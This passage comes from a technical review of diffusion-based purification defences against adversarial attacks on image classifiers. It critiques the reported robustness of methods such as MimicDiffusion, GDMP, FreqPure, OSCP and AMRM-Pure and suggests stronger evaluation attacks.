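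The lemma's condition is also very demanding, because it must hold for every colour value at once. Suppose that the estimate is poor, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the attacker has changed every value by the full 8/255. About 10% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would then be closer to their clean values than the cap, so the condition fails. The practical damage is smaller than that suggests, because the signs disagree only where the estimate falls between the clean and the attacked value, which would happen at about 150 values. As the estimate improves and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, that number rises to about 720. The disagreement is always in the direction of δ, so its effects add up instead of cancelling. By this calculation, the Manhattan distance keeps most of δ out early in the reverse process and lets much more of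 it in later.

### Short-range guidance and the guided interval

*MimicDiffusion* adds a second guidance term for the short-range case. It enlarges the estimate and the received image fourfold by bicubic interpolation, which computes new pixels from their neighbours, and takes the Manhattan distance between the results. According to the paper, the enlargement is a nonlinear operation that increases the distance and so turns the short-range case into the long-range one.

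This argument doesn't work. Bicubic interpolation is linear, since each new pixel is a fixed weighted sum of old ones. Enlarging x + δ therefore gives the enlarged x plus the enlarged δ. The total distance grows because there are more pixels, but the lemma depends on the gap at each pixel. In a uniform area where the estimate is 0.51, the clean image 0.50 and the attacked image 0.53, enlargement changes none of these values, so the estimate's differences from the two images still have opposite signs. If the second term helps, it must be for another reason, perhaps that it averages neighbouring pixels and so blurs the finest parts of δ.

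A third part of the design, applying guidance only in the middle of the reverse process, is easier to defend. Guidance runs from 50% to 20% of the schedule, which on ImageNet means from step 500 to step 200 of 1,000. Its strength is 1/ᾱ_t², without the factor Σ that would shrink it. On the standard linear schedule, this would be about 160 at step 500 and 2.3 at step 200. The received image therefore determines the content while a lot of noise is present, and the diffusion model finishes the picture without guidance.

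Those last 200 steps resemble an unguided DiffPure run, which on ImageNet starts at step 150. During them, the prior may remove whatever part of δ the guidance has put in. Limiting guidance to the interval also cut the time to purify one ImageNet image from 268 seconds, with guidance at every step, to 156 seconds, because each guidance gradient has to pass back through the diffusion network.

### How well MimicDiffusion resists attack

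The main tests in *MimicDiffusion* use AutoAttack with the 8/255 cap. On CIFAR-10, with the same WideResNet-28-10 classifier as in the GDMP tests, the paper reports 93.32% standard and 92.67% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the figures are 63.53% and 61.35%. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they are 66.92% and 61.53%, each with a spread of about ten points. Under BPDA with EOT, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 92.00%.

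The attack lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.65 points, so either the defence is excellent or the attack failed to find good perturbations. The attack is suspect because it computed its gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the reverse process with a numerical solver instead of storing every step. Any error in the solver makes the gradients less accurate.

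Lee and Kim had already shown how much the gradient method can affect measured robustness. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so their attacker builds a shortened copy of the purifier, computes exact gradients through all of it, and uses the resulting δ against the full purifier. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened copy. AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD with the shortened copy's gradients, leaving DiffPure at 63.60%. The main results for MimicDiffusion use both the weaker gradients and the weaker attack.

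The supplement to *MimicDiffusion* repeats the test with PGD, EOT and a shortened copy. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 80.86% and standard accuracy was 91.41%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 51.14% under a cap of 4/255, and standard accuracy was 62.25%. Part of the CIFAR-10 drop may come from a change of diffusion model rather than from the attack, because Song, Lai and colleagues' *Official implement for MimicDiffusion with Pytorch* lists different models for the adjoint and shortened-copy results.

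At 80.86%, the method would still be far ahead of the best unguided purifier that Lee and Kim tested with this classifier, which reached 55.82%. But the result depends on the length of the shortened copy used in the attack. DiffPure's 46.84% came from a copy with about 20 denoising steps, and a copy with about four gave 62.93%. The supplement doesn't state how long its copy was or whether it included the guidance. Until someone repeats the attack with both details specified, 80.86% is best read as a loose upper bound.

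The ablation, which removes parts of the method in turn, is more useful for the question of whether guidance restores δ. All rows are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with the 8/255 cap:

| Guidance terms | Distance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range only | Euclidean | 86.42% | 16.70% |
| Long-range only | Manhattan | 88.39% | 22.78% |
| Short-range only | Manhattan | 10.80% | 7.10% |
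| Both | Euclidean | 91.03% | 57.07% |
| Both | Manhattan | 91.30% | 89.10% |
| Both, middle steps only | Manhattan | 93.30% | 92.60% |

The reverse process starts from pure noise, so δ can reach the output only through the guidance. With the long-range term alone and the Euclidean distance, the purifier labelled 86.42% of unattacked images correctly, but only 16.70% of attacked ones. The guidance therefore carried enough of δ, or of its effects, to change most of the labels, which is close to direct proof that distance guidance can transmit an attack. But guidance in this design supplies all of the image's content and has to be much stronger than in GDMP, so the result doesn't show that GDMP's weaker guidance transmits as much.

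Replacing the Euclidean distance with the Manhattan distance gained only six points in that version. If keeping only the sign removed δ from the guidance, robust accuracy should have come much closer to the standard accuracy of 88.39%. The lemma therefore explains little of the final result. *MimicDiffusion* cites the larger gain of about 32 points from the same change with both terms present.

Nearly all of the improvement depends on the enlarged images. Adding them raised robust accuracy from 22.78% to 89.10%, which is hard to explain if they only repeat the first comparison at a larger size. Used alone, they gave chance-level accuracy even without an attack. Enlarging a picture loses almost nothing, so they should have been able to guide the reverse process to a recognisable image. Some of the 66-point gain may come from gradients that AutoAttack could no longer follow. Repeating the ablation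 with the shortened copy would have tested this.

Restricting guidance to the middle steps added 3.5 points of robust accuracy and two points of standard accuracy. The improvement is consistent with the last, unguided steps removing some of δ, but the attack is too weak for the size of the gain to mean much.

### The same purifier with and without guidance

GDMP's CIFAR-10 setting runs the diffusion network 144 times per image, in four runs of 36 steps, which is too many for an attacker to store in memory. Lee and Kim replaced it with a copy that still noises the image to step 36 in each run but denoises it in only six steps, for a total of 24 network calls. They ran 200 iterations of PGD through the copy, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, and tested the resulting perturbations on the full purifier, using 512 images.

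The version guided by squared error kept 24.06% robust accuracy, down from 75.59% under BPDA, which ignores the purifier when computing gradients. This drop of more than 50 points shows that BPDA badly overestimated the defence's robustness. Guidance isn't necessarily responsible, since purifiers without it also lose much of their robust accuracy under better attacks. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure at 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under their own attack. The 2021 purifier of Yoon and colleagues, which has no guidance either, fell from 66.91% to 33.48%.

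To find out what guidance contributes, one has to keep the purifier and the attack fixed and change only the guidance. Lee and Kim did this as well:

| Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust, BPDA with EOT | Robust, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The methods rank in the opposite order under the strongest attack from their order by standard accuracy. Guidance by squared error raised accuracy by 2.3 points on unattacked images but lowered it by 14.4 points on attacked ones. Guidance by structural similarity raised it by six points and lowered it by nearly 32. Both losses under attack are far larger than the uncertainty from testing only 512 images, but the 2.3-point gain is not, since it amounts to about 12 images.

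This is what we would expect if guidance restored x and δ together. The version with structural similarity reaches 93.75% accuracy on unattacked images, close to the 95.10% that Wang and colleagues measured for the classifier without a purifier, so it changes few labels on those images. Attacks also succeed against it nearly as often as they do against the classifier alone.

Lee and Kim don't give the guidance strength for either distance, so their table doesn't show that structural similarity is the worse one. The structural version may have had stronger guidance, and the ranking could change if the two were compared at equal standard accuracy.

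However, standard accuracy allows a rough comparison with unguided purifiers. DiffPure, which noises the image to step 100 once, had 90.07% standard accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests, almost the same as GDMP with squared error. Its robust accuracy was 46.84%, nearly twice GDMP's. Lee and Kim's own unguided purifier, which uses eight runs at increasing noise levels and averages ten outputs, reached 90.16% standard accuracy and 55.82% robust accuracy. The attacks used differently shortened copies, so the robust figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a defender could get about 90% accuracy on unattacked images without guidance by choosing other noise levels, while losing less robustness.

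### Switching guidance off

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) cites Lee and Kim's finding that GDMP was most robust with no guidance, and therefore evaluates GDMP with guidance off. The GDMP results in its tables thus describe an unguided purifier. The paper includes no new comparison of guided and unguided versions, so it shows that later researchers relied on the finding but does not replicate it.

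On CIFAR-10, that purifier had 92.45% standard accuracy and 36.72% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT through a shortened copy of the purifier. The robust accuracy is close to Lee and Kim's 38.44%, but the standard accuracy is almost five points higher than their 87.70%, even though both papers nominally used four runs of 36 steps. Neither paper explains this difference, which is about twice the gain from squared-error guidance in Lee and Kim's table. The evidence that guidance lowers robust accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raises standard accuracy.

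On ImageNet, with perturbations capped at 4/255, GDMP without guidance had 74.22% standard accuracy but only 0.39% robust accuracy. The likely cause is weak noise. The test used a single run with 45 noising steps. If these were steps of the full 1,000-step schedule, the noise was far below the level of 150 at which DiffPure kept 30.34% robust accuracy in the same test. Since a purifier can fail this badly without guidance, robust accuracy near zero is not enough evidence to blame guidance.

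*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* aims to reduce semantic drift in another way. It estimates how far each received image is from typical clean images, using the size of the score averaged over several light noise levels. Attacked images tend to have larger scores, so they get more noise, while cleaner images get less and keep more of their content. Adding this to the unguided GDMP on CIFAR-10 raised standard accuracy from 92.45% to 94.08%, and robust accuracy from 36.72% to 40.95% against an attack that recomputed the noise level at every iteration.

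Guidance had raised the first figure and lowered the second. This may be partly because distance guidance feeds every pixel of the received image into the reverse process, whereas choosing a noise level uses the image only to set a single number. But an attacker might still find a δ that gives an attacked image a score like a clean image's, so that too little noise is added.

### An easier gradient for the attacker

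Lee and Kim report that guidance lowered robust accuracy but don't explain why. Guidance may restore the perturbation, but it may also make the attacker's search easier. In an unguided purifier, the input affects the output only through the noised starting image, and the attacker's gradient has to pass through the diffusion network many times, accumulating errors and random variation. Guidance adds the received image directly at every step, with a known coefficient, which gives the gradient many short routes back to the input. If easier search were the whole explanation, equally harmful perturbations would exist for the unguided purifier too, but PGD would have failed to find them.

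The two explanations are hard to separate because both involve the same connection between input and output. A short path that can carry a gradient back to the input can also carry δ forward to the output. With squared error, the same coefficient multiplies δ as it enters a step and the attacker's gradient as it passes back through that step. Guidance therefore cannot improve the gradient in this way without also letting in some of δ, though it could let in only a little and still improve the attacker's search a great deal.

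The BPDA column of Lee and Kim's table gives some indirect evidence. BPDA's gradients skip the purifier entirely, so the short routes cannot improve them. The three versions ended within 1.6 points of one another in robust accuracy, but they started from different standard accuracies. The drop from standard to robust accuracy was 12.5 points without guidance, 14.4 with squared error and 19.7 with structural similarity. Errors due to the perturbation thus increased with guidance even here, but the reduction in semantic drift hid the increase.

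This evidence is weaker than it looks because guidance may also have improved BPDA's gradients. BPDA's substitute gradient is more accurate when guidance keeps the purifier's output close to its input.

Preprocessor-blind attacks avoid the problem, and in Wang and colleagues' test of such an attack, guidance raised robust accuracy slightly. GDMP's guidance therefore didn't restore enough of an ordinary PGD perturbation to do visible harm. Guidance did harm when the attacker could take the purifier into account in choosing δ. This fits the toy calculation, where the outcome depends on which directions δ lies along.

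Swapping perturbations between the guided and unguided purifiers would distinguish the explanations better. The tester computes one set of perturbations against each purifier, then tests both sets on both purifiers. If the perturbations made for the guided purifier are just as harmful to the unguided one, guidance mainly helped the search for perturbations. If they are harmful only when guidance is on, guidance restored something that the unguided purifier removes. Neither Lee and Kim's paper nor the later one on noise levels includes this test.

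The unguided figure of 38.44% is an upper bound and might fall under a stronger attack. Lee and Kim found that copying every run of a purifier doesn't always give the strongest attack. For example, against five unguided runs to step 100, a three-run copy gave a stronger attack than a five-run copy. They attacked GDMP's four runs with a four-run copy.

A lower figure for the unguided purifier would shrink the gap attributed to guidance in the three-way comparison. The guided purifier would be no safer, because the perturbations that reduced its figure to 24.06% work regardless of how easy they were to find.

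## Matching only selected parts of the input

Distance guidance compares whole images, so it restores the clean image x and the perturbation δ in equal proportion. A defender can try to change that proportion by filtering the reference image first. If a filter F keeps most of x and removes most of δ, the guidance pulls towards F(x) plus whatever remains of δ. The guidance still restores that remainder as strongly as the image content that passes the filter with it, so filtering works only if the attacker has put little of δ in the components that F keeps.

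Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a purifier called FreqPure on this idea in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*. In their conference slides, they say that at high noise levels earlier purifiers damage the image's content unless they are guided, but that guidance brings in the perturbation. FreqPure therefore uses only the clean part of the received image as guidance.

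### Amplitude and phase

FreqPure separates the two parts by spatial frequency. The discrete Fourier transform expresses each colour channel of an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves have few cycles across the image and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp outlines. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and changing the phase shifts the wave without changing its strength.

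Like DiffPure, FreqPure starts the reverse process from the noised input. At every step, the diffusion network makes the same estimate of the finished image that MimicDiffusion uses, and FreqPure takes the Fourier transform of this estimate and of the received image. At every frequency below a cutoff D_A, it replaces the estimate's amplitude with the received image's amplitude. At every frequency below another cutoff, D_P, if the estimate's phase differs from the received image's by more than a margin τ, FreqPure moves it to the nearest value within that margin. The inverse transform turns the result back into an image, and the defender draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian whose mean is a weighted sum of that image and x_t. The network takes x_{t−1} as input at the next step, so the corrected coarse content can influence the detail it generates.

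This procedure uses no gradient or guidance strength. Copying an amplitude has the same effect as infinitely strong guidance on that amplitude, and the waves above the cutoff get no guidance. Pei and colleagues constrain phase more loosely because they found that perturbations disturb it at every frequency, so copying it exactly would preserve some of δ.

Their best settings on CIFAR-10 were D_A = 3, D_P = 2 and τ = 0.2. On a 32 × 32 image, the amplitude cutoff of 3 covers the average brightness and 12 waves in each colour channel, and the phase cutoff of 2 covers only four of those waves. The received image therefore supplies 13 amplitudes and four approximate phases per channel, or 51 numbers for an image with 3,072 colour values. The phase margin of 0.2 radians lets a wave with one cycle across the image shift by about one pixel in either direction.

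These numbers are too few to determine what an object is, so most of the content must come from the noised starting image. (The printed algorithm begins with pure noise, but the text describes noising the received image, and only the second version could plausibly let a classifier label over 90% of images correctly.) The starting image contains all of δ, and the filter doesn't remove it but only prevents the correction at each step from adding the high-frequency part again.

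### Where the perturbation lies in the spectrum

The case for a low-frequency filter comes from a measurement on 512 ImageNet images. Pei and colleagues attacked the images with PGD and AutoAttack at several perturbation sizes, using five classifiers that included a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They then measured the percentage change in amplitude and the absolute change in phase between each original image and its attacked version. Both changes rose fairly steadily with frequency.

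The percentage damage to amplitude can rise with frequency because the perturbation δ grows or because the clean image's amplitude shrinks. Pei and colleagues note that the amplitude of natural images falls with frequency as a power law, typically with an exponent of 2 or 3. With an exponent of 2, a wave at frequency 10 has a hundredth of the amplitude of a wave at frequency 1, so a perturbation of equal size at both frequencies would cause a hundred times the percentage damage at frequency 10. The phase measurement has the same problem, because a given disturbance shifts the phase of a weak wave much more than that of a strong one. The curves therefore support the claim that the low-frequency part of an attacked image is mostly clean, but they don't show that δ itself is mostly high-frequency.

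*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by plotting the spectra of the perturbations themselves. The perturbations were concentrated at high frequencies, but the distribution of their strength differed markedly between attacks. An attacker therefore has some freedom over which frequencies δ occupies, and a perturbation made for an undefended classifier is not designed to avoid or target the frequencies that FreqPure keeps.

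Noise also does little damage to low frequencies when the noise level is low. Pei and colleagues prove that noising disturbs the amplitude and phase of every wave, and that the damage grows with the noise level. They take this as evidence that existing purifiers destroy too much. But Gaussian noise has the same average strength at all frequencies, so it does the least relative damage to the strongest waves, which in images are usually the low-frequency ones. For example, at step 100 the noise typically disturbs a low-frequency wave with a peak of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, in one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, by about 7%. A single run at that level leaves little coarse content to repair, although repeated runs or higher noise levels would leave more.

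### FreqPure's results

Pei and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet-28-10 classifier and perturbations capped at 8/255. Standard accuracy was 94.53%. Robust accuracy was 88.28% under Lee and Kim's attack, which uses PGD with EOT through a shortened copy of the purifier. It was 90.43% under AutoAttack and 91.60% under BPDA with EOT.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the method's reported accuracy is 77.15% standard and 65.04% robust under PGD. The best DiffPure setting in the same comparison, which added noise up to 0.3 of the schedule, reached 48.24% robust accuracy. The stated cap on perturbation size is 8/255, but MimicDiffusion's developers measured its listed result at 4/255, so the comparison may mix attacks of different sizes.

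The CIFAR-10 figures would make FreqPure far better than any purifier that Lee and Kim tested. To find out which part of the method is responsible, Pei and colleagues added the constraints separately, using PGD on the same classifier:

| Taken from the received image | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.89% | 53.52% |
| Low-frequency amplitude | 90.82% | 87.11% |
| Low-frequency phase, copied exactly | 94.14% | 79.30% |
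| Low-frequency phase, within the margin | 94.53% | 80.47% |
| Amplitude, and phase within the margin | 94.53% | 88.28% |

Allowing a margin for phase gives almost the same accuracy as copying the phase exactly. On the 512 test images, this yields two more correct classifications without an attack and six more under attack, so the table doesn't show that the margin keeps out any of δ.

The amplitude row is much more surprising. Copying 13 amplitudes per channel raised standard accuracy by about three points and robust accuracy by nearly 34. The step copies content from the attacked image and removes nothing directly from the higher frequencies, where most of δ is supposed to be. If the gain came from reduced semantic drift, accuracy on unattacked images should also have risen by more than three points. One possible explanation is that attacks on the unguided purifier work by steering the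 coarse content towards another class, and that fixing the amplitudes prevents this. But the positions of the waves remain free, so the attacker can still rearrange much of the picture.

The attack may also have failed to find good perturbations. To change amplitudes, an implementation has to convert the image into amplitudes and phases and back. The gradient of a phase is inversely proportional to the amplitude, so it becomes very large for the weak waves at high frequencies. If the code passes gradients through this conversion for every wave, numerical errors could make the attack fail even though the purifier leaves those waves unchanged.

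The results fit this explanation. Moving from BPDA to PGD through the shortened copy lowered FreqPure's robust accuracy by only 3.3 points, while the same change lowered DiffPure's by about 35 points in Lee and Kim's tests. With a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, FreqPure's robust accuracy was 92.19% under PGD and 87.89% under AutoAttack, whereas PGD was the stronger attack on every other purifier tested against both in that comparison. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are hard to evaluate because accurate gradients are difficult to compute.

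Huang and colleagues list a very different result for FreqPure on the WideResNet-28-10: 92.19% standard accuracy, 59.39% robust accuracy under PGD and 77.35% under AutoAttack. They may have taken these numbers from an earlier version of the FreqPure paper, since the current one carries a notice that its results have been updated. Whichever explanation is right, two published figures for robust accuracy under PGD differ by 29 points. The lower one is still well above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim measured for DiffPure. (Both later papers print 56.84% for DiffPure, which is probably a copying error, and against that number FreqPure's advantage shrinks to under three points.)

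### Adding the filter to adaptive noising

MANI-Pure keeps FreqPure's reverse process and changes the noise added before it. The defender divides the received image's spectrum into eight bands and computes the average amplitude M in each. Each band gets a weight of about 1/M^γ, with γ between 1.6 and 1.8, so the bands with the lowest amplitude get the largest weights. An inverse Fourier transform turns these weights into a map with one value per pixel, and the defender multiplies Gaussian noise by the map.

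Huang and colleagues intend this to put more noise at the frequencies where perturbations do the most damage. The formula as printed can't do that, because multiplying independent noise by a different factor at each pixel makes some places noisier than others but leaves the average spectrum flat. To put more noise at high frequencies, a defender would have to multiply the noise's Fourier transform by the weights instead. The per-pixel map can still help if it happens to put more noise where δ is strong.

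They tested the parts on CIFAR-10 with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text:

| Noise | FreqPure's filter | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 86.52% | 85.55% |
| Adapted | No | 87.30% | 86.33% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 91.77% | 90.17% |
| Adapted | Yes | 94.14% | 91.02% |

Adding the filter to the adapted noise raised standard accuracy by 6.8 points and robust accuracy by 4.7. Most of the improvement over the plain purifier came from the filter, since adapted noise alone added less than one point to either.

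These gains are probably reductions in drift. The attack used only ten PGD iterations and lowered the unguided purifier's accuracy by one point, so it was evidently weak against the purifier. Huang and colleagues defend the short attack by showing that more iterations barely changed the results, but uninformative gradients would produce the same result. In this weak test, the accuracy lost to the attack grew from 1.0 to 3.1 points when they added the filter to the adapted noise. This would be expected if the filter let some of δ through, although the difference is only about 11 images.

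On the WideResNet-28-10, where the listed accuracies under attack are much lower, the full method reached 92.57% standard accuracy and 61.32% robust accuracy under PGD. Huang and colleagues give no result on this network for adapted noise without the filter, so the filter's contribution under the more damaging attack is unknown. Adapted noise raised robust accuracy about two points above FreqPure's 59.39%.

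### Edges as a condition

A defender can also reduce the received image to a line drawing. OSCP, a purifier described in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024), passes the attacked image through the Canny edge detector, a fixed procedure that marks where brightness changes sharply. The edge map gives the diffusion model the outlines but not the exact colours between them.

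OSCP uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose encoder compresses the attacked image into a form called a latent. The defender adds noise to the latent up to about step 200. A network then estimates the clean latent in a single step, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. Lei and colleagues trained the network on noisy latents that also contained perturbations computed against a ResNet-50, so that it would learn to remove both. OSCP supplies the edge map through ControlNet, an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion follow a drawing. Purifying an ImageNet picture takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 9 for GDMP and 11 for DiffPure.

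The defender could instead condition the model on a caption of the image. Lei and colleagues avoid captions because an attacker can also fool the captioning model, and a wrong caption would lead the purifier to draw the wrong object. The Canny detector has no trained weights, so attacks on neural networks do not transfer to it directly.

They also remove a direct path from the attacked latent to the output. The usual one-step network computes

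output = c_skip(t) · z_t + c_out(t) · (estimate of the clean latent)

where z_t is the noised latent. Lei and colleagues set c_skip to zero because they expect the term to keep most of the adversarial noise. In their ablation, this made hardly any difference. Across five noise levels, removing the term changed robust accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.2 points on 500 images and left standard accuracy exactly the same. Their formula for the factor, σ²/(t² + σ²), explains why. If σ is 0.5, a common choice, the factor is already below 0.001 at step 20. The noise level mattered far more, with robust accuracy rising from 43.4% at step 20 to 68.4% at step 250 without the term.

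The edge map had a modest effect. Without the special training, it raised standard accuracy from 75.0% to 77.0% and robust accuracy from 72.4% to 73.2%. With that training, it raised standard accuracy from 74.0% to 76.8% and robust accuracy from 72.6% to 75.0%. These gains represent 4 to 14 of the 500 images. Standard accuracy rose more than robust accuracy in both cases, which suggests that the edges mainly reduce drift.

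In the main ImageNet test, with a ResNet-50 and perturbations capped at 4/255, OSCP had 77.63% standard accuracy and 74.19% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The attacks in that test were probably generated without accounting for the purification step, since PGD with the same cap lowered GDMP's accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

Lei and colleagues ran an adaptive test with Diff-PGD, an attack that includes a diffusion model in the search for δ. With δ capped at 8/255, OSCP kept 59.0% accuracy on the ResNet-50 and 34.1% on a vision transformer, while DiffPure kept 53.8% and 16.6%. But the noise went up to step 250 for OSCP and only to step 100 for DiffPure, so the higher noise level may account for much of the difference.

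Huang and colleagues later included OSCP in their ImageNet tests with CLIP. OSCP had 71.6% standard accuracy and 65.7% robust accuracy under their ten-step PGD attack, compared with 70.7% and 66.0% for DDPM++, an unguided purifier. The two purifiers use different diffusion models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the edge map, but it provides no evidence that edges improve robustness.

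### Relations between patches

In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to preserve how the parts of an image relate to one another. They use a masked reconstruction model, which divides an image into patches, hides some of them and predicts the hidden ones from the rest. Attention weights determine how much each visible patch contributes to each prediction. In one example, the model reconstructs a hole in a roll of tape mainly from a similar hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack too small to see, it relies instead on distant patches with different colours and shapes.

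Ideally, the defender would change the attacked image until its attention weights matched those of the clean image, but the clean image isn't available. Dou and colleagues therefore lower the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared error on the hidden patches. They repeat the step

x_new = Clip(x_old − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x_old)))

where λ is the step size and the clipping limits the total change. This is PGD run in the defender's favour.

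The procedure starts from the received image, and clipping keeps the result near it. Unlike guidance, the procedure has no guided reverse step and no term that pulls the result towards the received image. One version uses a diffusion model, MaskDiT, as the reconstruction model, but the defender still adjusts the input to lower a loss.

To justify the substitution, Dou and colleagues prove that the loss on attacked images is at least half the loss on clean images, plus a term that grows with the change in attention, minus a constant. The loss must therefore be high when the change in attention is large enough to outweigh the constant. A low loss means only that the patches fit together, and the patches of a picture from another class may fit together just as well. When they measured 100 attacked images from each dataset, the loss and the change in attention fell together during purification,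 which supports the method for the perturbations they tried.

The tests used 200 PGD iterations, 20 random draws per gradient and what Dou and colleagues describe as exact gradients. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16 and the 8/255 cap, they list these results:

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% |
| AMRM-Pure with a masked autoencoder | 89.66% | 42.21% |
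| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 94.91% | 52.07% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned | 93.85% | 63.94% |

The masked autoencoder, a simpler model that doesn't use diffusion, only matches DiffPure's robust accuracy, so the gain with MaskDiT may come as much from the better generative model as from the patch relations. Fine-tuning with the classifier's loss, which trains the purifier directly for correct labels, added another 12 points. On ImageNet with a ResNet-101 and a perturbation cap of 4/255, AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT but no fine-tuning had 32.29% robust accuracy, compared with 30.15% for DiffPure, but AMRM-Pure's standard accuracy was two points lower.

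The sign function in the purification step complicates the attack because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates the printed formula exactly therefore learns nothing about how the correction depends on the input. A smooth substitute would avoid this. The stronger attack clearly did much more than ignore the purifier, since it cut the masked-autoencoder version's accuracy on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 to 40.53%, compared with 78.89% under BPDA. A smoother gradient might still lower accuracy further.

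### Attacks on what the filter keeps

Each of these purifiers preserves something different, and an attacker who knows what it is can aim δ there:

| Kept from the received image | Left to the generative model | Where an attacker could put δ |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels (GDMP) | Little, if guidance is strong | Any pattern the diffusion model doesn't remove |
| Low frequencies (FreqPure) | Texture and fine outlines | Gradual changes in brightness or colour |
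| Edges (OSCP) | Colour and texture between the edges | False edges, or gaps in faint ones |
| Patch relations (AMRM-Pure) | Small changes that make patches easier to predict | Changes that keep the patches consistent |

FreqPure can preserve part or all of a low-frequency perturbation. In the earlier example of a low-frequency wave with a peak of 0.1, an attacker can add a wave of the same frequency with a peak of 8/255, or about 0.03. If the two waves line up, the amplitude grows by 31%, and FreqPure copies the whole increase at every step. If the attacker shifts the added wave by a quarter of a cycle, the phase changes by about 0.3 radians. The margin lets the reverse process undo at most 0.2 radians of that change, even if the diffusion model would have restored the original phase.

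The cap on individual pixels doesn't prevent a low-frequency attack. A single wave with a peak of 8/255 in all three colour channels has an overall length of about 1.23, slightly more than the 1.08 that Liu and Wei measured for ordinary PGD perturbations. But only 75 of the image's 3,072 independent directions lie below the amplitude cutoff, and the classifier may respond weakly to most of those 75. FreqPure's filter is a good choice if the classifier needs coarse content to recognise objects but is hard to fool by changing that content. Researchers have built low-frequency attacks on the screen images that AI agents read, so coarse perturbations can work in at least one setting.

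Pei and colleagues did include the filter in their PGD attack, since they computed gradients through a shortened copy of the purifier. In principle, such an attack would end up perturbing the preserved frequencies even though it wasn't designed to target them, but the odd results make it doubtful that the gradients were good enough. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report an attack restricted to those frequencies.

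The edge map poses a different problem for an attacker because the Canny detector uses thresholds to decide whether each pixel is an edge, and ordinary gradients cannot pass through that decision. Lei and colleagues report no attack that replaces it with a smooth substitute. If each pixel can change by at most 8/255, an attacker can change the brightness difference across a boundary by up to 16/255 by lightening one side and darkening the other. This is too little to erase a strong outline but may be enough to add or remove faint lines in fur, water or clouds.

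FreqPure copies the low-frequency amplitudes, so a tester can avoid the gradient problem by restricting δ to the 75 preserved directions and computing it with ordinary PGD on the classifier alone. The tester then runs the purifier on the attacked images. If many of them are misclassified while their unattacked copies are classified correctly, the filter keeps too much. If few are, the tester still has to attack the noised starting image, which the filter does not change.

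## Guiding by the classifier's own confidence

The purifiers described so far rely on the received image to decide what to preserve, so they can also preserve the adversarial perturbation δ. In *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use the classifier instead. Their method, COUP (short for Classifier-cOnfidence gUided Purification), changes the image at each reverse step so that the classifier becomes more confident in whichever class it currently ranks first. Dhariwal and Nichol also followed a classifier's gradient, but towards a label the user had chosen. COUP needs no label or reference image.

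### What denoising removes

Zhang and colleagues claim that denoising gradually removes the information a classifier needs, until some images cross the decision boundary between two classes. Distance guidance would limit this loss, but they say it can also keep the image in the region where the attack works.

The diffusion model moves images towards more probable ones, and if two classes overlap, the most probable images may lie on the boundary between them. In the paper's toy data, each point is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves with means of −0.5 and 0.5 and a variance of 1. The curves overlap so much that their sum peaks at 0, on the boundary. For a point at 0.2, in the upper class, the score is about −0.15, so denoising pulls it towards the boundary. The gradient of the log confidence in the upper class is about +0.45. Adding the two gives +0.30, which points towards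 the centre of the class.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score already points towards a class centre when classes are well separated. Clean photographs of frogs and ships hardly overlap, so the toy data probably exaggerate the problem for finished images, though noised photographs overlap more.

### The update

COUP adds the gradient of the classifier's confidence to the score:

dx = {f(x, t) − g(t)² · [s_θ(x, t) + λ · ∇ log max_y p(y | x)]} dt + g(t) dw

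Here s_θ is the diffusion model's score, w is random noise, and time runs backwards from t* to 0. The other two terms are f = −½β(t)x and g² = β(t). In the step-by-step notation used for the other purifiers, this corresponds to

x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + λ · Σ · ∇ log max_y p(y | x_t), Σ)

The maximum selects the leading class, so each step raises the classifier's confidence in it at the expense of the others. If another class takes the lead, the guidance switches to it. The strength of the guidance also depends on how sure the classifier is. With two classes, it is proportional to the probability of the less likely class, so it is greatest near a tie and almost vanishes when the classifier is certain.

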